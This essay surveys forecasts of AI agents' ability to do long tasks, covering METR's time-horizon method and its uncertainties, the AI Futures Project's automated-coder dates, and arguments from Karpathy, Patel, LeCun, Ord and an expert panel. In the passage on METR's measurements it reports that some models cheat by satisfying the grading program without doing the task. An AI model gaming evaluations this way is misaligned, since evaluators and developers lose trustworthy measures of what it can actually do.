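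Greenblatt, however, believes that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. He thinks a very fast engineer with mediocre judgment could contribute a great deal to this research if people supplied the ideas, and that AI might resemble such an engineer after moderate improvements. He thinks AI is at least several years from matching the judgment of the best researchers.

In a LessWrong comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one reader doubted that even this would bring distant advances much closer. The reader suggested that current AI mostly speeds up discoveries that the available computing power has already made easy. An advance otherwise two years away might then come sooner, while one 15 years away would arrive at about the same time. In that case the surprising results would matter mainly because they bring in revenue, which pays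 for more computing power. Greenblatt's trials can't settle this, because the question is about which ideas AI research needs next.

### Are long projects just many short ones?

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at METR, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she considers how well people can divide tasks of different lengths among several workers. They can't usefully divide an hour of work on one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day spent writing a simple game is a little easier to divide, but someone working on the game's rules keeps needing to know how the graphics work. A month's work divides fairly well, and people nearly always divide a project that takes several person-years.

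She concludes that most long software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each, much as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred very short tasks. If that were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, using written records to coordinate. One reader of the Redwood Research blog guessed that most tasks would break down into even smaller pieces of eight hours each.

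Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into small tasks will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers to manage without this understanding might take two months. An agent limited to 80-hour tasks could not produce that plan, even if it could do every piece of the project. But she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

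FastRender partly supports both her argument and her doubts. Its planners managed to divide up a browser, but Terzian mainly criticized the overall design, where one would expect problems if nobody understands the whole.

The word "consistently" also matters. A project of one person-year contains about 25 tasks of 80 hours. If an agent succeeds at each of them half the time and can't tell when it has failed, its chance of getting all 25 right is about one in 33 million. If a test reveals every failure and the agent can try again, it needs about two attempts per task on average, so it can finish the project with about twice as much work, unless some of the tasks are too hard for it. Cotra's argument therefore works best on the same easily checked projects as Greenblatt's. On other projects, agents would have to be much more reliable, and in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in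 AI* Greenblatt put the 80% horizon of the best public models on METR's tasks at only a little over an hour.

If long projects divide this easily, the time one person would need is a poor measure of their difficulty. Cotra's colleague Tom proposed using the time a large human team would take instead. The two measures are nearly the same for METR's tasks, which last at most about 20 hours, but they could differ widely for much longer projects. An agent's time horizon, measured by how long one person would take, might then rise sharply even though the agent had become only slightly better at difficult work.

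### The objection that these projects are easy to delegate

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post used much the same idea to question what his results mean. The commenter proposed measuring a project by how long each worker has to stay on it. By this measure, a project is a three-day task if an unlimited supply of people could finish it by each working three days and then leaving for good, even if one person would need years.

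Rewriting an existing program scores very low on this measure. A newcomer can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing code and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The next person can do the same without knowing much about the project. The commenter thought the projects Greenblatt described might really have horizons of a few days or a week. Agents do well on them largely because the work is easy to hand over, so one shouldn't expect them to do as well on work that is harder to hand over.

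The commenter added that a huge team working like this would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and would leave code hard to maintain. AI rewrites seemed to have the same faults. The low code quality in Greenblatt's trials and Software Improvement Group's poor rating of FastRender are consistent with this.

A browser is close to the commenter's ideal case, because it has public tests and Chromium can serve as the original program. Someone could add one missing function to SWB in an afternoon without understanding its layout code. By this measure, completing a browser would show that agents can do a great many short tasks and keep the results working together. It would be much weaker evidence that they can handle a project that requires one person to keep a complicated problem in mind for months.

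Greenblatt called this a good point and broadly agreed. He thought it reasonably likely that the horizon was only a few days on the commenter's measure. But he objected to the unlimited supply of workers, because his own estimate assumed that the AI would cost between 1% and 100% as much as people. He suggested capping the team's total labour at about 100 times what the project would normally need.

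He also argued that an AI with a one-week horizon on the new measure, meaning one that could replace a team whose members each stay for a week, might speed up AI research a lot. An ordinary one-week horizon would be much less important. Agents may also become better than people at working this way, since they can already absorb a complicated situation very quickly if someone has written it down clearly.

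The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, but expected them to differ from what a year-long horizon suggests. AI would be weaker at learning on the job and would do best on work close to its training, and people would stay closely involved for longer. Greenblatt said he was very uncertain how much splitting up the most important work can achieve, even with far more labour available.

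The objection mostly weakens the inference from large software projects to other work. Greenblatt's agents still did months of useful programming, whether that counts as one long task or many short ones. The commenter also wrote that even a more cautious extrapolation suggested that AI would outperform people on virtually any project done at a computer within two to four years.

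## The view that task length can be extrapolated

Extrapolations like this often start from METR's time horizons. METR devised the measure because ordinary benchmarks are of little use for predicting distant models. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that a test that challenges today's models will be too easy for those of 2035, and that nobody has yet written tests those later models would find hard. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, can therefore appear on the same chart as models that write whole programs. Time horizons have risen at a fairly steady rate since 2019, and people who hold this view expect the rise to continue.

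### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

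METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

AI agents then try each task several times, and a program grades every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

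$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. For a probability of 80%, β(ln *h* − ln *t*) has to equal ln 4, which gives the relation between the two horizons:

$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

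A flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β was between about 0.8 and 1. The gap has since been wider for some models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a factor of nearly 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

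A constant risk of failure per minute would give a factor of only about three, so the wider gap fits Greenblatt's view that some tasks are harder for AI than others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Agents also usually finish several times faster than people, so it doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

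The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days) and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

### The measurements so far

METR puts the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

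The recent figures are much less certain than the older ones. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that stops the fitted curve from following a few results too closely), which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The confidence interval still runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

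To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, and that the interval for Mythos was 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

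Some models also cheat, for instance by satisfying the grading program without doing the task. Metavert reports that this kept METR from producing a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An evaluator can count such attempts as failures or successes, or leave them out, and each choice gives a different horizon. When a model cheats often, the scoring rule can affect the horizon more than the model's ability does.

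The human times are uncertain too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in these times matter. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

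This is expected, because an error that makes every task seem twice as long raises all the points on the chart equally and does not change the slope. The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it without more data from METR.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. In one task METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations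 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR estimated how long people would take on the longest new tasks because timing them would require too much work. All the timed attempts in the original study add up to about 15 months of full-time work. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take 30 months, and doing the same for year-long tasks would take 30 years. The chart will therefore depend more on estimates as it extends to longer tasks.

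### From 12 hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful. An AI that could learn that much might handle work that depends on that knowledge. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes about 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)).

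The date then depends on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the task lengths for 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America gives four months and wrongly attributes it to the original chart, which showed seven months. The table counts forward from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. For 80% success, the starting length is 1 hour 3 minutes, METR's first published figure for that model. That is about 7.3 doublings short of a month.

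| Doubling time | Growth per year | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | 8-fold | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |

On easily checked projects, Greenblatt's estimate is past a month already.

Someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time has to wait 10 to 23 months longer than someone who accepts 50%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all. He also notes that there is no comparable data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects similar trends at higher success rates because the 50% and 80% trends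 are similar. That is reasonable but untested, and even at a similar growth rate, agents would reach a given task length much later at those success rates because they start from a much lower point.

The 80% column also depends on the starting model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos at 4 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting from Mythos instead of Opus 4.6 moves the date from July 2028 to around the beginning of that year.

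The estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is also uncertain. Its interval, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, almost as many as the whole projection. With a four-month doubling time, a true horizon of 66 hours would have put the month-long task in July 2026, and one of 5 hours would put it in October 2027. Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all the models alike. The projection depends on both the slope and its starting point, the horizon of Opus 4.6.

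### Which years to count

The choice of start date for the trend moves the 50% forecast by 13 months. The original study's central estimate for a month-long horizon was mid-2029, based on the trend since 2019. The study also reported that the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but expressed little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

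So far the faster trend has been more accurate. With a doubling time of 207 days, the study's figure of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, would grow to about 5 hours by February 2026. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Five hours is at the very bottom of the confidence interval, so that result alone does not quite rule out the slower trend, but anyone who relied on the slower trend in 2025 probably underestimated progress.

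The faster trend may not last, though. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies recently increased their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly, which they could do while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the budgets themselves. The recent doubling time would then reflect a one-time rise in reinforcement learning's share of those budgets.

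The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

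This probably makes recent progress look more impressive. Models took 21 months to get from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 40 minutes, mostly across the easy stretch. They then took only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase across a harder stretch. But the result does weaken the extrapolation, because if two tenfold increases can differ so much, we can't assume that the next one, from 16 hours to a month, will be like either.

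### What a month-long task would mean

The people METR timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the agents succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a month of work for a newcomer might take someone who knows the project 9 to 33 hours. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore replace only a few days of an experienced employee's work on familiar code.

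METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program can grade them, they rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. Witkin thinks these differences make the chart almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace office workers. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones.

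This partly answers Witkin by suggesting that messiness lowers the trend line without making it less steep. But even the messiest task in the study was graded automatically, and METR itself has since found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole of their work.

Naam makes a more direct comparison, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' use of AI. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

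A fixed gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such differences. But he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. This is more of a warning than a new trend, because it covers only four months at one company.

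A year-long task is even harder to define. METR counts something as one long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. If Cotra is right that most big software projects split into pieces of a few weeks, there may not be many true year-long tasks for METR to add, and a year-long horizon would be little better than a month-long one as a guide to ordinary projects.

Gregory Lewis (2026) takes the doubt further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Going from month-long to year-long tasks might take a huge improvement in ability or almost none. The projection can still be used to estimate when an agent will be able to finish a particular month-long job, without knowing how much cleverer the agent has become. But a straight line on METR's chart does not show that ability itself is growing exponentially.

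METR has also tried measuring AI ability in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to say how long the whole task is. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already made the training more than 20 times faster, so the easy improvements were gone. The six models METR tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would buy 22 hours of a person's work. The best model improved the training speed by only about 1.5%.

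### How the AI Futures Project gets to a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses time horizons to predict when AI will take over AI development. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI developer. The group extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for that job, then adjusts for the help AI gives to its own development in the meantime.

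Both steps involve much guesswork. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, that is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours, and a steady doubling every four months gives July 2028. If it needs ten work-years, the date is August 2029. If AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the two dates become November 2027 and May 2028. Even an endless series of doublings would then take only 40 months, so the speed-up matters more than the exact length of task required.

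The group's December 2025 model also accounted for limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which slow the growth of computing power. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, reports that the model's central date for the automated coder was May 2031, about four years later than in the earlier model. Revenue growth is another way to check a scenario. If AI companies' income grows as fast as the scenario requires, customers probably find the systems as useful as it assumes, and the companies can pay for the computing power it needs.

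The group brought its dates forward again in November 2026, mainly because of a METR study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

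The AI Futures Project compared this speed-up with the one in *AI 2027* and found that it had arrived five months ahead of the scenario. thezvi quotes the project's new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can take over all of AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also expects it in 2027. They gave no separate date for the automated coder in these statements, but an AI that can do all of the research can also do the coding, so their forecasts imply an automated coder by 2027. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

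Whether the acceleration continues depends on what caused it. If AI caused most of it, better AI should keep shortening the doubling time. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. If the acceleration came from spending, it will end when spending stops growing so fast. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause, because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the published report.

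The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused work on its most capable models again and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. A two-week pause is about a ninth of a four-month doubling time, too little to matter to a forecast that gives only the year. Lifland and his colleagues are calling for a much longer, industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make their own forecast dates wrong.

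## The view that dependable autonomous work is much further off

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern, which makes the AI Futures Project's dates look very early. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work for five years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he chose ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said it was mostly intuition, from some 15 years of watching predictions about AI turn out right or wrong. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard.

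He had also just spent over a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT, and had found agents "not net useful" for it. For example, he had written his own routine for sharing results between eight graphics processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one because most code on the internet uses it. They were more help when he rewrote one component in Rust, a language he was new to, because he had a working Python version and tests to compare it with. Greenblatt's easily checked projects have the same advantage. But Karpathy concluded that agents would be slow to take over AI research, since so much of it is code that nobody has written before.

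He soon changed his mind about the agents. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that he thought they had crossed a threshold of coherence in December. In a February post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes how an agent built him a video dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He still thought agents needed human direction and judgment.

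In March, Karpathy let an agent improve a 630-line program that trains a small language model. Fortune (2026) quotes no date from him, but it does quote a post in which he called doing the same at a leading AI company "just engineering", though far more complex. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined Anthropic in May to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up the company's research on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge.

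Karpathy does not seem to have updated his estimate of a decade. In October 2026 he wrote that advanced AI now does in weeks what took highly experienced people years, but that most professionals see only a modest benefit (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*). By his own account, his experience with nanochat is therefore out of date, though his argument about reliability doesn't depend on that experience.

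### The march of nines

Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car, and the car drove perfectly. Karpathy thought the product was nearly ready. In October 2025 he still didn't consider the problem solved, because there were few such cars, they were expensive to run, and he believed people in remote centres helped them more than passengers realised.

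Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. He told Patel that production software is similar, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. SWB is good enough for its owner to read the news, but a browser for the public has to keep hostile pages away from its users' passwords every time.

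Gary Marcus's objection to METR's chart, that a 50% standard says nothing about dependable performance, is closely related. METR's own formula shows how much the standard matters. Rearranged, it gives the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the odds of success by about ten, so the horizon *h* has to grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 1/β. If horizons double at regular intervals and β stays the same, every nine takes the same amount of time. METR's trend and Karpathy's march of nines therefore follow the same pattern, and one can accept both.

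The time needed to add a nine of reliability depends on β. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a β of roughly 0.57. At that value, each added nine requires a horizon nearly 60 times longer, or almost six doublings. The table starts from that model's 80% success rate on one-hour tasks in February 2026 and shows when agents would reach higher success rates on tasks of the same length.

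| Doubling time | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Four months | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 196 days | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |

With a doubling time of four months, each added nine of reliability takes nearly two years, which is close to the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. These dates are rough, because the curve may have a different shape at such high success rates. METR's original study found steeper curves, on which a nine would take 13 to 17 months. But tasks that agents can't solve at all would cap the success rate.

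The best reply is that the agent doesn't have to be this reliable if something else catches its failures. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, tests catch 95% of its failures, and it tries again whenever a test fails. About one accepted result in 80 will then be faulty, compared with one in five without the tests, with no improvement in the model. But this works only where good tests exist, and a browser's conformance tests can't show that it has no security holes.

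Karpathy also says that each extra nine of reliability takes a constant amount of work, not time. If AI does more of the work, the nines could arrive faster. Patel suggested to him another reason software might take less time than cars. Self-driving teams spent much of their decade teaching cars to understand what they saw, whereas language models already have a broad understanding of the world. Using them in a new field might be more like moving a working self-driving car to another city. Karpathy wasn't sure how reliable this understanding was, but he agreed that software would spread much faster than anything physical.

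If each additional nine of reliability took less time to reach than the last, that would be evidence against his view. For example, if agents' failure rate on unfamiliar one-hour tasks fell from 10% to 1% in a few months, and then to 0.1% in even less time, the comparison with self-driving would no longer hold.

### Agents that don't learn the job

Even a reliable agent may be a poor employee if it doesn't learn on the job. Patel (June 2025) made this argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. They tidied transcripts and picked out clips to post online, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors also had faults at first, but they noticed what he and the audience liked and became very good, whereas the models did not improve with practice.

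Patel compares correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the notes are. Models do adapt to corrections within a session, but they lose most of this when it ends. Some tools, such as Claude Code, carry a written summary forward. Patel found that Claude Code would still undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary didn't include the reason for the change.

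He therefore expected AI to do many parts of office jobs while people kept the jobs. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do his company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave 2032 as his date for AI that learns any office job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) put human-level learning on the job 5 to 10 years away.

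In that essay he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that other laboratories prepare their slides differently and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. He thinks people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

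By mid-2026 Patel had set out the best reply to his own argument, which is that a model may not need to change permanently to learn a job if it can read everything that happened there. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this as a bet on fitting an employee's first six months into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of full-time work would come to around two million words, which is a lot of text but not an absurd amount for a machine. But people also learn from things nobody writes down, such as a colleague's expression on hearing a suggestion.

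Patel has another reason to doubt that training will make up for this. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. He suspects that models have improved mainly because companies give them more and better examples of each skill, and much less because they have become better learners. The companies reply that they pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

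It also matters whether a model can practise the skill on a large scale. A company can let a thousand copies of an agent attempt the same change to a piece of software, each with its own copy of the code. But Amazon would block a thousand agents going through its checkout, so the company has to build imitation websites for them to practise on. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to master everyday computer use than programming, even though a program can check whether an order went through. Agents can easily practise building a browser, and the result is easy to check.

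On 13 November 2026, Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, especially mathematics, and evidence such as METR's study of Anthropic. He thinks AI may soon be as good at AI research as the best people, and that automated research would then fit many years of progress into one.

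Patel had found this argument "super implausible" less than a year earlier. He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability. He still believes that today's models lack it, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 24 November 2026) repeats that this makes them less productive. He has changed his mind about how long the problem will last, because he no longer thinks AI has to solve it before taking over AI research.

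His original argument therefore still explains well why agents struggle to replace employees today, but it no longer supports a late date by itself. It could be tested directly by giving an agent and a new employee the same job and comparing them in the first week and after six months. If the agent improved as much as the person without anyone retraining it, the argument would be wrong. The argument was never a strong reason to expect an AI-built browser to take long, because the web's standards are public and the project's own files record most of what an agent needs to remember.

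### Are language models the wrong path?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence, however much companies improve them. In 2022 he proposed building systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. He also argued in 2023 that a language model's errors accumulate. If each word has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the answer is still correct falls exponentially with its length.

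The simple version of the argument about errors has not held up well, because it assumes that an agent never notices its mistakes. Coding agents run tests and correct themselves. The claim that models need to understand the world through more than text is harder to dismiss.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a related objection, which Patel put to Karpathy. Animals have to make sense of the world without labels, so perhaps an AI should also learn directly from what it sees instead of from huge amounts of human writing. Karpathy answered that evolution gives animals a head start. A zebra can run within minutes of being born because most of what it needs is already built in. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine a similar head start.

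At OpenAI he had also worked on an attempt to skip that step, an agent that was meant to learn to use web pages by trial and error with a mouse and keyboard. It almost never did anything right by accident, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Companies now train agents for the same job on top of language models, and these work much better. This suggests that language models are at least a useful step toward the final system.

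LeCun would have a stronger case if a different kind of system matched today's agents after training on far less data. If an agent built on a language model could master an unfamiliar machine with about as much practice as a person needs, that would be strong evidence against him. His argument is about human-level intelligence in general, so he could be right even if a language model builds an excellent browser next year.

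### The cost of further progress

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has studied how AI progress depends on computing power, expects cost to slow progress from 2027. In work that Patel cited in December 2025, Ord compared the published results of OpenAI's o-series, its early reasoning models. He inferred that companies would need about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning to get an improvement similar to that between GPT generations.

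In his June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten years. The computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow faster only until it takes up most of the training budget. Patel thought that the supply of chips and electricity, and the share of the economy that companies can spend on training, would also limit total computing power after 2030. Progress would then have to come from better algorithms. He concluded that AGI would probably arrive either this decade or much later.

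People who expect faster progress can point out that Ord's estimate relies on a few charts of early reasoning models. The time horizons METR measures have kept rising quickly since then. If AI is already speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, better algorithms may also arrive sooner than Patel assumed in 2025.

But results from 2026 can't rule out a slowdown that Ord expects from 2027. If horizons keep doubling every four months through 2027 and 2028, he was wrong. A return to a doubling time of seven months or more would support him, provided that METR has enough long tasks by then to tell the difference.

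### From ability to use

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a group at Princeton that evaluates AI agents, thinks people pay too much attention to the agents' ability. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that other factors also decide whether an organisation can use an agent. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly, although he accepts that AI improving itself could make his approach a poor guide.

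In December 2025, Patel also expected slow progress but rejected this sort of explanation. He noted that skilled immigrants fit into a new country's economy almost immediately. He argued that companies would adopt AI quickly if it were as capable as those immigrants, so slow adoption shows that the models still lack something. Narayanan's view would look stronger if agents could do a whole job in realistic trials but employers still took many years to use them. If employers replaced whole teams within months of such trials, Patel would have been right about adoption.

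### What the expert panel forecast

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel about AGI. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Institute also surveys the public.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, which requires AI to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

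The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

Without that assumption, an expert who gave exactly these answers would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s, so saying "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates the panel's confidence.

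These dates can't be compared directly with a date for an automated coder. An automated coder only has to do the programming at one AI company, which may not release it. The panel's AGI has to be for sale at a limited price and do well in every office occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. Someone could expect the automated coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

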